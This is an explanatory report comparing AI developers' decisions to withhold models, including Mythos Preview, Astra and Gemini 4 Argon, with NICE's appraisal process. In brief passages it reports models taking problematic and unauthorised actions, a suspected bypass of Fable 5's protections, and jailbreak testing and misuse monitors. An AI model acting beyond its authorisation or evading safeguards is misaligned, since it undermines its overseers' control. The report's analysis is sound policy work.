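# Recording decisions not to deploy an AI capability, with lessons from health technology appraisal

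## What a decision not to deploy is, and how health technology appraisal works

A non-deployment decision is a decision to withhold, restrict, delay or withdraw an AI system or one of its capabilities. AI developers make such decisions about their own models, and hospitals, government agencies and companies make them about systems they could buy or already run. Some of these decisions are permanent, but many last only until a safeguard works or a test result comes in.

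When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. Some regulatory frameworks also require developers to give their reasons for deploying. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites European Commission guidance as an example. By contrast, a decision not to deploy often leaves no record. People outside the organisation then cannot learn from it or contest it, and once the staff who made it have moved on, nobody inside can say when it should end.

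It is hard to measure how often organisations decide not to deploy an AI system, because these decisions often leave no public record. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) searched a public database of 2,109 AI incidents and found 91 in which an organisation had abandoned an AI system, under 5% of the total. In 77 of the 91, the system was already in use. The database collects public failures, so it will miss nearly every system that an organisation quietly decided not to deploy. Chappidi and Singh therefore also surveyed practitioners and received 28 usable responses describing 12 abandoned projects, many of them stopped before launch. Most respondents reported no particular process for making the decision. The sample is tiny and came through professional networks, but it is consistent with people making these decisions without recording them.

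### Neighbouring decisions

Chappidi and Singh use two terms that overlap with non-deployment. Non-development is a decision not to build a proposed system, and abandonment is a decision to stop building or using one. A team that drops an idea at the planning stage has not made a non-deployment decision, because there is nothing yet to deploy. Switching off a running system is both non-deployment and abandonment. Abandonment does not include restrictions or delays, so the researchers left out of their count, for example, the hiring-software company HireVue, which removed facial analysis from its screening algorithm but kept the product. Withdrawing a single capability in this way is still an ordinary non-deployment decision.

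Two decisions that Anthropic announced in November 2026 show the difference between building and deploying. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and its alignment work. Amodei also announced a pause in the general release of new frontier models until the company's filters against misuse improve. The pause is a decision not to deploy, while the delay is a decision about building, because there was not yet a model to release or withhold.

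A safety filter, by contrast, works on individual requests within a system that people already use. It might block a request for working malware, then let the same user's next question through. Nobody deliberates over each block, and writing a justification for each would be useless. But the policy behind the filter can change who has access to a capability. Suppose a developer sets its filters so that ordinary customers cannot get a whole class of help with computer security, while researchers it has vetted can. The developer has then moved a capability from general availability (release to any customer who accepts the ordinary terms of use) to restricted access (release only to users it has selected or vetted). That choice deserves a record just as much as a decision to hold back a whole model, such as Anthropic's withholding of Claude Mythos Preview.

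A decision record is a document that states what an organisation decided, who decided it, on what evidence, and what would change the decision. AI developers have little tradition of writing decision records, whereas health services have a long one. Many countries have a public body that decides whether the health service should use a treatment or device, based on evidence of its benefit and cost. This process is called health technology appraisal. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) carries it out and advises the National Health Service (NHS). NICE's *Technology appraisal data* counts 1,094 appraisals since March 2000, containing 1,443 separate recommendations, and anyone can download a spreadsheet that lists them all. About 85% of the recommendations are favourable. The page also counts 153 appraisals in which the company never submitted its evidence.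 In these cases, NICE tells the NHS, on the record, that it cannot make a recommendation and why.

### One appraisal from start to finish

Before NICE considers whether the NHS should use a company's new medicine, it defines the question in a document called the scope. According to NICE's *The scope*, this document sets out which patients the appraisal covers, which outcomes matter, and which costs count and over what period. NICE sends a draft to the company, patient groups and professional bodies for comment, normally for 28 days.

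The scope also lists the possible comparators. A comparator is what doctors would use, or what would happen, if the health service did not adopt the new treatment. NICE looks first to established practice in the NHS, which may be an older drug, an unlicensed one that doctors routinely prescribe, or no treatment at all. The scope includes a wide range of comparators, and the committee later decides which are the right ones, a choice that NICE's manual calls crucial. The choice matters because a drug that looks impressive compared with no treatment may offer little benefit over a cheap generic that patients already take. For a withheld AI model, the comparator is whatever its would-be users do without it, including using a competitor's model.

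The company then prepares its submission, for which NICE's *Developing the guidance* allows 56 days in a standard appraisal of a single medicine. The company fills in NICE's template and, if it submits an economic model, provides a working copy with full access to the code. Its medical director, or an equally senior officer, must sign a statement that the company has disclosed all the clinical trial data needed to address the scope, wherever it holds them. The company must also agree that medicines regulators may pass their trial data directly to NICE. A company could still withhold an unfavourable trial, but a named person would have to sign a false statement, and NICE could still get the data from regulators.

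NICE then passes the submission to an external assessment group, whose reviewers critique the evidence and often rework the company's model with their own assumptions. NICE and the group can send the company questions, which it has 14 days to answer. The group writes its own report and is responsible for its contents. The company may check the report for factual errors.

All of this goes to a committee, which usually meets online with the public and press able to watch. Members declare their interests. Clinical experts and patients help to clarify the evidence, the assessment group answers questions about its report, and the company's representatives respond to the committee and correct factual errors. The committee then considers the commercially confidential material in private session, and the company has to leave before the members agree a recommendation. NICE's own staff stay in the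 room but take no part in the decision. The committee normally decides by consensus, and any vote is noted in the minutes. NICE publishes unconfirmed minutes within 28 days.

If the committee supports the medicine in the way the company and the experts proposed, NICE can go directly to a final draft. If the committee wants to refuse it, confine it to research or restrict it more tightly than they proposed, NICE normally has to publish draft guidance and invite comments for 28 days. A refusal therefore involves more steps than an approval, which is roughly the opposite of the usual practice in AI. The draft guidance explains how the committee interpreted the evidence and, where appropriate, gives the assumptions it preferred and the highest cost it would accept for a given health gain. Commenters can say that the committee overlooked or misread evidence, and the committee usually meets again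 to consider the responses.

NICE's guidance executive checks that the committee's final draft keeps to the question it was given. The company and the other formal consultees can then appeal before the guidance becomes final. Recommendations range from routine use, through use while more evidence is collected, to an explicit recommendation that the NHS should not use the treatment. If the recommendation is favourable, the NHS is normally legally required to make funding available within three months. Whatever the result, NICE's manual requires the committee to explain its reasoning with reference to the evidence, the experts' contributions and the comments it received.

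### Measuring value for money

A committee needs a common unit of benefit to compare a cancer drug with a treatment for arthritis. NICE uses the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which its glossary defines as one year of life in perfect health. Two years at half of full quality also equal one QALY, so a treatment can add QALYs by lengthening life or by improving its quality.

The committee then looks at the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio, the price of each additional QALY compared with current care:

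ratio = (cost of new treatment − cost of comparator) ÷ (QALYs with new treatment − QALYs with comparator)

Suppose the new medicine costs £12,000 more per patient than the comparator and adds 0.3 QALYs. The ratio is 12,000 ÷ 0.3, or £40,000 per QALY. If the company offers a discount that cuts the extra cost to £9,000, the ratio falls to £30,000 per QALY, even though the medicine's health benefit is the same.

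Whether £30,000 is good value depends on what else the money could do. The NHS has a fixed budget, so paying for a new drug means not paying for other care, often for patients unknown to the people making the decision. NICE would ideally set its limit at the cost of a QALY in the care that gets displaced, but it says it lacks the information to calculate that figure precisely, so it uses a range. Since April 2026 the range has been £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY, up from £20,000 to £30,000. The government made the change, which is the first to the standard threshold since NICE was founded 26 years ago, according to NICE's question-and-answer page. NICE expects to recommend three to five more medicines a year as a result, on top of about 70. It will not reconsider past refusals solely because the range has changed.

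If £35,000 spent elsewhere in the NHS produces one QALY, as the upper figure assumes, then £12,000 would produce about 0.34. The new drug yields 0.3, so adopting it at full price would reduce the population's health by about 0.04 QALYs per patient treated. At the discounted price, the NHS would give up about 0.26 QALYs to gain 0.3, a net gain of about 0.04. If £25,000 is enough to produce one QALY elsewhere, adopting the drug would reduce the population's health at both prices.

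The committee does not accept or reject a treatment automatically at any ratio. Below £25,000 per QALY, it normally bases its decision on the estimate, and if it still wants to refuse, it must say what it doubts about the model or the figures. Between £25,000 and £35,000, it must also address how certain the estimate is, whether the calculation misses any benefits, and the effect on health inequalities. Above £35,000, the higher the ratio, the stronger the case on those points must be. NICE also lets committees give extra weight to QALYs gained by people with very severe conditions, multiplying those QALYs by 1.2 or 1.7. With the smaller multiplier, the drug in the example would cost about £33,000 per QALY at its full price.

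### What a lower price can repair

Because health technology appraisal weighs a treatment's benefit against its price, a lower price can reverse many refusals. *NICE's new methods*, a critique of the institute's recent reforms, gives examples of two kinds of refusal. NICE turned down amantadine as a treatment for influenza because the evidence did not reliably show that it worked. In 2016 it turned down Orkambi, a drug for cystic fibrosis, because the likely benefit did not justify the price. A discount could in principle reverse the Orkambi decision, but it could do little for amantadine, which needed better evidence.

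NICE has built its procedure around refusals that a lower price could reverse. If a committee says no at its first meeting and its assumptions are clear, NICE tells the company what they are. The company has seven days from the meeting to say whether it accepts them and will increase a simple discount. If the new price looks likely to lead to a recommendation, the committee's chair can decide that no second meeting is necessary. A company that misses this chance can make a better offer during the consultation. By then the committee may have published its maximum ratio, which the company can use to work out the price it needs. If the maximum is £30,000, the maker of the drug in the example knows that the drug's extra cost per patient has to come down to £9,000.

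An AI developer that holds back a model usually can't resolve its concerns by cutting the price. If the worry is that the model would help people break into computer systems, halving the subscription price wouldn't help and may well make the problem worse. The developer needs safeguards that withstand attack, or evidence that the danger is smaller than it looked. Anthropic's pause on general releases is of this type, since Amodei tied its end to better filters. Organisations deciding whether to build or use a system of their own are closer to NICE's position. In the survey by Chappidi and Singh, limits on money, staff or computing power played a part in 9 of the 17 cases where a project stopped or, in the respondent's view, should have stopped, and ethical concerns played a part in three. A cheaper system might have been enough to solve the problem for some of the projects with limited resources.

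Apart from price, four differences weaken the comparison with medicine. First, NICE appraises other organisations' products, while an AI developer judges its own. Ziosi and colleagues note that in aviation a regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, whereas AI companies apply risk thresholds that differ between firms. Second, a medicine remains the same molecule between appraisals, but developers keep updating their models and users keep connecting them to new tools, so the evidence behind a decision can be out of date within months. Third, the NHS can stop buying a drug, but nobody can recall a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, once others have downloaded them. Fourth, the confidential material in a NICE file is mostly prices and unpublished data, whereas a frank account of why a model is dangerous may teach readers how to cause the harm.

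## How AI developers have recorded their decisions to withhold

AI developers published several non-deployment decisions in 2026, some in a system card, others in a blog post or a chief executive's essay. These records have no standard form, so it helps to ask the same five questions of each: what the developer withheld, from whom, for what stated reason, on what evidence, and what would end the restriction. Anthropic answered these questions most fully in its April decision on Claude Mythos Preview.

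### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 7 April 2026, announced that Claude Mythos Preview, the company's most capable model so far, would not become generally available. It was the first system card Anthropic had published for a model that most of its customers could not use. The company gave access to a limited number of partners that maintain important software infrastructure, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Their terms allow them to use the model only for cybersecurity.

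Anthropic's main reason was the model's skill at breaking into software. In testing, it found zero-days (flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about) in major operating systems and web browsers. It also turned many of them into exploits (working attacks) with very little human steering. Defenders can use this skill to find and repair flaws, but attackers could use it just as well. Anthropic therefore decided to give defenders access to the model first.

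The card gives a lot of evidence for the capability. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic ran, in each of ten attempts. Anthropic now considers this test too easy to be informative. CyberGym is a harder test in which a model has to rediscover known vulnerabilities in real open-source projects from a short description. Mythos Preview scored 0.83 over 1,507 tasks, compared with 0.67 for Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous best model.

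Anthropic also built a test from the Firefox browser. It gave Mythos Preview 50 categories of crash that Opus 4.6 had discovered in one version of Firefox and asked it to turn them into an attack that could copy a secret file. Mythos Preview exploited four distinct bugs, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had already fixed the vulnerabilities in the next version. The test also left out the browser's process sandbox and some of its other defences, so success in it falls well short of breaking into an ordinary user's computer.

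Outside testers got mixed results. The model completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that they estimated would take an expert more than ten hours, and that no other frontier model had completed. But it failed in a simulated industrial environment, and it found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. The simulated networks also had weak security and no active defenders. Anthropic reported these failures and caveats, which lets readers judge how far the capability goes. However, the tests measure only what the model can do, not how many extra attacks a general release would cause.

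Anthropic's staff were the first to use the model, and the company decided on their access separately. Early signs in training suggested that the model would be very capable. For the first time, Anthropic held a 24-hour review of a model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, before giving staff wide access. The company wanted some assurance that the model would not damage the internal systems it worked with. The model passed, and Anthropic made an early version available to staff on 24 February, six weeks before the card came out.

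Anthropic reports in the same card that early internal versions of the model took a few problematic actions, and that it found some problems in its safety processes after using the model internally. Late in the evaluation, it also discovered oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating its models' capabilities. If the company had recorded only that the model passed a review, readers would have had too favorable an impression.

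Anthropic is much vaguer about what would end the restriction. It writes that it is developing the next generation of general-access models and their safeguards, and that it will use what it learned from Mythos Preview. It does give some idea of the safeguards. Automated monitors sort partners' worrying activity into three classes: prohibited uses such as building computer worms, high-risk uses such as developing exploits, and frequently innocent uses such as looking for vulnerabilities. The monitors don't block partners' requests, but in future general-release models with strong hacking skills, Anthropic plans to block the prohibited uses and, in many or most cases, the high-risk ones.

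This tells us roughly what has to improve. But the sections on the release decision and on hacking contain no test that the blocks must pass and no date for a review. Nor do they explain whether Mythos Preview itself could ever become generally available. (Anthropic released a version of Mythos to the public in June, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Fortune*.)

The card uses the word "release" in more than one sense. Anthropic writes in one place that it decided to release the model to a small number of partners, in another that the model "has not been released", and in a third that it is the most cyber-capable model the company has released. Each statement makes sense in context, but a reader who saw only one could easily misunderstand the decision.

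### When the formal policy does not require the refusal

In a footnote to the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic explains that its decision to withhold the model from general availability "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The policy is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, so one might have expected it to be the source of such a decision.

Under that policy, Anthropic assessed the risks from chemical and biological weapons, from misaligned models and from AI that speeds up research. It concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. For novel chemical and biological weapons, it expected the risk to stay low even if it made the model generally available. The card covers hacking in a separate section, outside these assessments. The policy covers the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and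 a wave of computer break-ins could do great damage without reaching that level.

So Anthropic's policy for managing dangerous models did not require it to withhold this one. The company deserves some credit for withholding the model anyway, since no policy can foresee every danger.

The drawback is that the policy sets no conditions for ending a restriction that did not come from it, so outsiders can't use it to find out when Anthropic should lift the restriction or to predict what Anthropic will do with the next model that is good at hacking. They also can't tell who made the decision. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final determination on risk assessments under the policy, but the card attributes the decision to withhold only to "we".

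NICE's committees also use discretion, but they follow a published procedure that specifies what they must explain. Anthropic explained at length why it withheld Mythos Preview, but the next developer in that position may choose not to.

OpenAI's decision about its Astra model, in August, did come from a formal policy, its Preparedness Framework, which was first published in December 2023 and sorts dangerous capabilities into levels. OpenAI announced that it had concluded from test results and expert assessments that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" under the framework. It had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the High level for hacking, one step below Critical. It published the new conclusion within a day of reaching it and slowed Astra's release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

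OpenAI could justify withholding Astra because nobody could rule out that it was critically dangerous, without having to show that it was. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to release the model, much as a drug company has to supply the evidence for its own medicine.

The framework also sets out, at least in part, what would end the delay. Under the version OpenAI published in April 2025, a model at the High level needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys it. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development. "Sufficiently" leaves a lot of room for judgement, but an outsider knows which policy the decision has to satisfy, unlike with Mythos Preview.

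Anthropic's record from the same month is much thinner. In a risk report, the company disclosed a model that it called only "Model 2" and wrote, "We do not currently have plans to release this model externally." Axios reported that Anthropic was using the model heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, alongside its Mythos 5 model.

That sentence answers two of the five questions, what is withheld and from whom, and it is useful to know that the model exists. But the sentence gives no reason for withholding it. A developer might withhold a model because it is dangerous, because it costs too much to run, or because a better one is nearly ready. Only the first is a safety decision, and readers would want to see the evidence of danger.

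### Restrictions that began with a government

In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after launching Fable 5 as a locked-down version of Mythos 5. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic says it cut access to powerful AI models* reports that the company had received a US national security directive banning all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the models. Anthropic wrote that the government apparently believed it had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's protections, so the public got the reason second-hand, through Anthropic's understanding of what officials believed.

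Two weeks after that, on 26 June, OpenAI confined a release to a limited preview following government concerns.

A developer in this position can easily say what it has restricted and for whom. It may not be free to disclose the reason or the evidence, some of which it may not have seen. It can usually record whether officials ordered the restriction or only asked for it. The developer can't lift an ordered restriction alone, but agreeing to a request is still its own decision, which it should be able to defend.

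### Google's head start for defenders

Google restricted two models to cyber defenders in 2026. The first, in July, was 3.5 Flash Cyber, a relatively cheap model specialised in security. Google DeepMind (2026) announced that only governments and trusted partners would get it, in a limited pilot, because the technology could help attackers as well as defenders. They would use it through CodeMender, Google's tool for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. Google also offered CodeMender's basic functions to ordinary customers, but with its generally available models instead of 3.5 Flash Cyber. Google DeepMind gave no date for wider access to the model, writing only that access would be "expanding over time".

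Google also set up the Fairwind Program, a standing arrangement for this kind of access. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* describes the members as a trusted group of cloud customers, government agencies and security partners. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* names governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications services as examples of high-priority defenders. The program is meant to let defenders repair their systems before attackers have equally strong models.

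The larger case was Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new flagship. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced it on 30 September as "rolling out soon". *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026) reported that the first outside users were trusted defenders in the Fairwind Program. Developers, businesses and consumers would get it later, starting with paying API users and AI Ultra subscribers.

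Google gave several reasons for releasing Gemini 4 Argon in phases. It considered a phased approach necessary for capabilities at this level, and it was still adjusting the model's guardrails with feedback from early testers. It was also strengthening its safeguards against misuse for hacking and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and taking part in the US government's voluntary process for access to models before release. Kanchwala (2026) noted in *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* that Google gave an order in which people would get the model but no date for general launch.

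Google reported as evidence that Argon could find, confirm and fix critical vulnerabilities without human help. In one case, it found a flaw that earlier frontier models had missed in healthcare software used by hospitals around the world. The flaw exposed sensitive personal information. Zorz points out that Google did not name the software or disclose whether anyone had patched the flaw, and that the vulnerability discovery results came from internal tests. Results like these are evidence of danger, but they are also good advertising, and it's hard for readers to know whether Google chose what to publish to show the danger or to promote Argon.

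The defenders received a version of Argon without its guardrails against hacking. Anthropic made a similar choice when it decided not to block its partners' requests to Mythos Preview. In both cases the developer gave a small group a less restricted model and relied on having picked trustworthy users. If one careless partner lets its account be stolen, the thief gets the model without the safeguards that apply to ordinary customers. A record of such a decision should therefore describe how the developer vets users in as much detail as a system card describes filters.

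The restriction on Argon lasted 13 days. On 13 October Kavukcuoglu announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. According to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026), developers and businesses can use the model through the programming interface, and subscribers to Google's AI Pro and Ultra plans can use it in Google's apps and search. Google also expanded the Fairwind Program to hundreds more partners, so what vetted defenders can do with the model still seems to differ from what ordinary customers can do.

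Google published a long safety report, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), with the wider release. It covers the Fairwind Program, the model's hacking capabilities measured against Google's own critical levels, and tests by outside organisations. It also covers how well the safeguards resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around them. Google had been working on these safeguards when it restricted the model.

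The detailed evidence therefore arrived when the restriction ended, so outsiders had only the announcement for those 13 days. This is defensible for such a short delay, since it would be odd to spend longer writing the justification than the restriction lasts. But nobody outside Google could have known on 30 September that the delay would be short. If the safeguards had proved hard to fix and the delay had lasted six months, the same brief announcement would have been the only explanation.

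### Anthropic's pause on general releases

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei states the release pause and the condition for ending it in the same sentence (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The pause lasts until Anthropic can improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. The company had found that they "were not yet at the standard" it believes more capable models require.

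The remedy matches the reason unusually well here, but the rest of the passage is vague. Amodei says some launches have been delayed but doesn't name the models or say when the pause began. He doesn't describe the standard, how Anthropic tests against it, or how far the filters fell short. He writes only of general release, so Anthropic could presumably still give new models to selected users, as it did with Mythos Preview.

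Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed full internal deployment of a frontier model, limiting its use while it continued testing and strengthened monitoring and controls. This is the same kind of decision as the 24-hour review of Mythos Preview in February, but Anthropic disclosed less about it. For Mythos Preview, it gave the model's name, the length of the review and the date staff got access.

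The essay announced a delay in training, a pause in general releases and a limit on internal use, and some press reports mixed them up. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) distinguished the training delay from the paused launches. But in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Nolan (2026) described the training delay as a pause in the release of the next model. Johnson linked the six weeks to a model that Anthropic had delayed releasing to both the public and its own employees. In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) reported the release pause correctly but gave a much broader reason for it, to let safety and security keep up with the pace of development.

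The confusion matters because the training delay had a date and the release pause did not. Anthropic may extend the training delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. A business that planned around new Claude models in January would be relying on the date for training, not release. Investors were also paying attention, and Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Recording each of the three decisions in its own short entry would have avoided most of the confusion.

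### Withheld features

A developer can also release a system but withhold one of its features or one way of accessing it. OpenAI, which had released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, did this with voice cloning in March 2024. Its *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* presented Voice Engine, a model that can imitate a speaker from a 15-second recording. OpenAI was already using the model for the preset voices in its products, but it let only a small group of partners clone new voices, citing the risk of impersonation, especially in an election year. The partners had to get the original speaker's consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial.

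OpenAI set no date for a wide release, but it described what one would need. It wanted a way to verify that speakers had knowingly added their own voice, and a list of prominent people whose voices the system would refuse to imitate. It also urged banks to stop using voice recordings to confirm customers' identity, so some of the preparation depended on other organisations.

In February 2025 OpenAI offered deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, in ChatGPT but kept the underlying model out of its API, the programming interface other companies use to build products on OpenAI's models. OpenAI explained in the tool's system card that it was still reconsidering how to assess the risk that AI could persuade people at scale. It withheld the model because of doubt about whether the tests measured the right thing, rather than because of a bad test result.

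OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks tracked under its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, and in June it made deep research models available through the API. A reader would have had to compare separate documents to find out whether OpenAI had resolved its doubts about persuasion or had simply stopped treating them as a reason to wait. Reasons published inside a product announcement often have this weakness, because the next announcement is about the next product and nobody is responsible for revisiting the old reason.

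OpenAI did tell people about these restrictions. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Anthropic changed course in June 2026 after criticism that it was quietly downgrading certain requests to its most capable model. If users don't know they are getting less than the full model, they can't ask why, and they may blame the model for a poor answer caused by the company's policy.

### The five answers compared

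The table covers the decisions for which a developer gave its own reason. It leaves out the two June 2026 restrictions that followed government intervention, as well as "Model 2" and 3.5 Flash Cyber, where the developers disclosed little.

| Decision | What | From whom | Stated reason | Evidence | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice Engine, 2024 | Cloning of new voices | All but a small group of partners | Impersonation, especially in an election year | Demonstrations and small trials | Checks on speakers' consent and a list of forbidden voices; no date |
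| Deep research, 2025 | Access through the API | Outside developers | Uncertain risk of persuasion | Existing tests, which OpenAI was reconsidering | A new approach to assessing persuasion; no date |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | The whole model | All but vetted partners | Skill at finding and exploiting software flaws | Detailed tests, including failures | Unclear for this model; better safeguards for later ones |
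| Astra, August 2026 | Prompt release of the model | Prospective users | OpenAI could not rule out critical hacking capabilities | Test results and expert assessments | Sufficient safeguards under the Preparedness Framework |
| Gemini 4 Argon, September 2026 | The whole model | All but trusted defenders and Google staff | Safeguards not yet ready | Google's own tests, then a full safety report | Stronger safeguards; Google widened access after 13 days |
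| Anthropic's release pause, November 2026 | General release of new, unnamed frontier models | Ordinary customers | Misuse filters below the necessary standard | Anthropic's own finding, without figures | Better filters; no stated pass mark or date |

The quality of the evidence varies, from dozens of pages on Mythos Preview to half a sentence on the release pause, but Anthropic's card shows that a developer can publish it in detail. Developers are worst at answering the last question, which is what would end the restriction. Even the best entries name only something that has to improve, without giving a result that would be good enough. Someone waiting for Anthropic's next general release can't tell whether the filters have to stop 90% of dangerous requests or 99.9%, or whether Anthropic is close to either figure.

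Developers have some experience of writing such conditions. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic paused some training after its models took unauthorised actions, and it moved about 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams. Each reassigned team had to meet security exit criteria before returning to its previous work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). For the release pause, the equivalent would be a named test of the filters, a score the filters must reach, and a date by which Anthropic will report on progress even if they haven't reached it.

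## Naming exactly what is withheld, from whom and for how long

The first entry in a decision record should be a category with a fixed meaning. AI developers don't have such categories yet, which is how Anthropic came to use "release" in several senses in one system card. NICE had too many categories, with 33 recommendation options across its programmes for medicines, devices, tests and procedures by 2024. The programmes had different remits, and most of the variation was in the sections that explain what a recommendation means in practice. NICE worked with users of its guidance to cut the 33 options to four types, which it hoped users would understand quickly and find easier to carry out.

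### NICE's four types of recommendation

The first type, "can be used", means that there is enough evidence of benefit and value for money for routine use. For a medicine, the three-month funding duty then normally applies. If the medicine is likely to cost the NHS more than £40 million in any of its first three years, NICE can allow longer, normally up to three years.

The second type is "can be used" while more evidence is collected. A medicine of this type goes into managed access, which means patients can get it for a limited period and a dedicated fund pays for it. If NICE later turns the medicine down, patients who have not yet had it can no longer get it. Hospitals may also use a device or test of this type during evidence collection, but the NHS has no duty to pay for it.

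"More research is needed" means the technology can be used only in research, again with no duty to pay for it. "Should not be used" means the evidence does not support the technology's benefits and value for money, and the committee doesn't expect further evidence to change this.

Each type specifies what the NHS may do, and the reasons appear elsewhere in the guidance. "Should not be used" can apply to a drug that costs too much or to a procedure that is unsafe. An AI developer could likewise record the category and the reason separately. But the type alone doesn't always determine what happens in practice, since the second of the four comes with funding for medicines but not for devices.

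### What a favourable label can hide

NICE counts about 85% of its recommendations as positive, but that figure includes "optimised" recommendations, which allow a treatment only in specific circumstances. For example, NICE might limit a drug to patients who have already tried a cheaper one, even though the drug's licence covers everyone with the disease.

Darrow, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *What is the Recommended Level of Patient Access?*, measured how many patients these recommendations leave out. The researchers work at the Office of Health Economics in London, and the drug companies' trade body, the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI), commissioned and paid for the study. They calculated a score for each decision:

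M = (p ÷ P) × 100%

Here P is the number of patients covered by the medicine's licence and p is the number covered by NICE's recommendation. Both figures come from spreadsheets that NICE publishes to help hospitals plan their budgets.

Excluding decisions for the Cancer Drugs Fund, NICE labelled 64 of its 135 positive decisions in 2023 and 2024 as optimised. The researchers had enough information to score 30 of the 64. The average score was 31%, and 23 of the 30 covered half of the licensed patients or fewer. Earlier studies by the same office had scored 40 decisions from 2015 to 2019 and 16 from 2020 to 2022. Across the three studies, 58 of 86 optimised decisions, about two thirds, covered no more than half of the licensed patients.

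The individual scores are rough. Vibegron, a drug for overactive bladder, scored 4.9%. NICE recommends it only for adults who can't take the older antimuscarinic drugs. For P, the researchers used all 5.4 million adults in England with the condition, including any who take no medicine for it. For p, they used the roughly 268,000 people who are prescribed a similar drug, mirabegron, each year. Some people eligible for vibegron presumably take neither drug, so the true share is probably higher. The average score fell only from 39% in 2015–2019 to 36% in 2020–2024, though the study describes NICE's decisions as getting narrower.

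The label "optimised" also doesn't show who narrowed the use. In ABPI's *Reasons for NICE 'Optimised' Recommendations and Terminated Appraisals* (2021), companies gave their main explanation for 46 optimised decisions. In 15 cases, it was that the company had not submitted evidence for all the licensed patients. ABPI's members added that companies usually did this because they expected NICE to refuse wider use. An AI record has the same gap if it shows that a model went only to selected customers but not whether the developer, a regulator or the customers wanted the limit.

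A positive decision can cover very few patients. *NICE fails to approve lenacapavir for HIV PrEP* (Collins, 2026) reports that NICE approved cabotegravir, an injection that prevents HIV infection, only for people who can't effectively use preventive pills, about 1,000 a year. The maker of lenacapavir, a newer injection, did not accept the same limit, and in September 2026 NICE declined to approve its drug. Only the cabotegravir decision counts as positive, although neither drug was approved for most people at risk of HIV.

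The success rate can fairly be calculated with or without optimised recommendations, and the two results differ widely. ABPI (2026) followed medicines approved by the European regulator and found 220 uses that had reached an outcome at NICE. NICE recommended 159 of them (72%), but 66 of those recommendations were optimised, meaning they covered only part of the patient population. The other 93 uses, 42% of the total, were recommended for the full population.

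NICE's four types of recommendation make it harder to see when a drug is withheld from some patients, because "can be used" now covers both full and optimised recommendations. A reader has to check whether the sentence includes the words "within its marketing authorisation" or names a smaller group. Darrow and colleagues ask for optimised decisions to be reported separately. Their funder has an interest in the outcome, but they are right, because someone who needs the drug cares more about whether they are in the recommended group than about whether NICE was favourable.

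### "Not assessed" is different from "refused"

The other 61 uses in ABPI's count include some that NICE refused and some whose appraisals it "terminated", or ended without a recommendation. *A turning tide on NICE's HTA termination rate* (2026), by the consultancy IQVIA, found 123 terminated appraisals between 2008 and June 2025, 15% of those started. In 108 of them, the company had provided no evidence. The other 15 ended after the company had provided evidence, six of them after NICE had published draft guidance.

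NICE gives the NHS varying explanations for non-submissions. Medthority's *NICE Terminates Tecentriq Appraisal* (2025) reported that Roche thought there was unlikely to be enough evidence that its cancer drug atezolizumab was cost-effective for one group of lung cancer patients. Another company made no submission for tislelizumab because it was not going to launch the drug in the UK for the use being appraised, according to Medthority's *NICE Terminates Appraisal for Tevimbra in NSCLC* (2025). In ABPI's survey, the most common reason, in 10 of 29 cases, was that a company couldn't charge different prices for different uses of one medicine, so a low price for the new use would have put its income from earlier uses at risk. In none of these cases had a committee assessed the evidence and decided against the drug.

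Scotland handles such cases differently. Its appraisal body, the Scottish Medicines Consortium, issues "not recommended" advice if a company makes no submission in an acceptable time (*'Not Recommended' advice following non-submission by a pharmaceutical company*, 2025). This gives hospitals a clear instruction, and the company can still submit later and have the advice replaced. But the advice is easy to misread. Prescriber (2025) reported in June that the consortium had "rejected" bempedoic acid for reducing cardiovascular risk, and explained only further down that the manufacturer had made no submission. The consortium had already accepted the same drug for treating high cholesterol.

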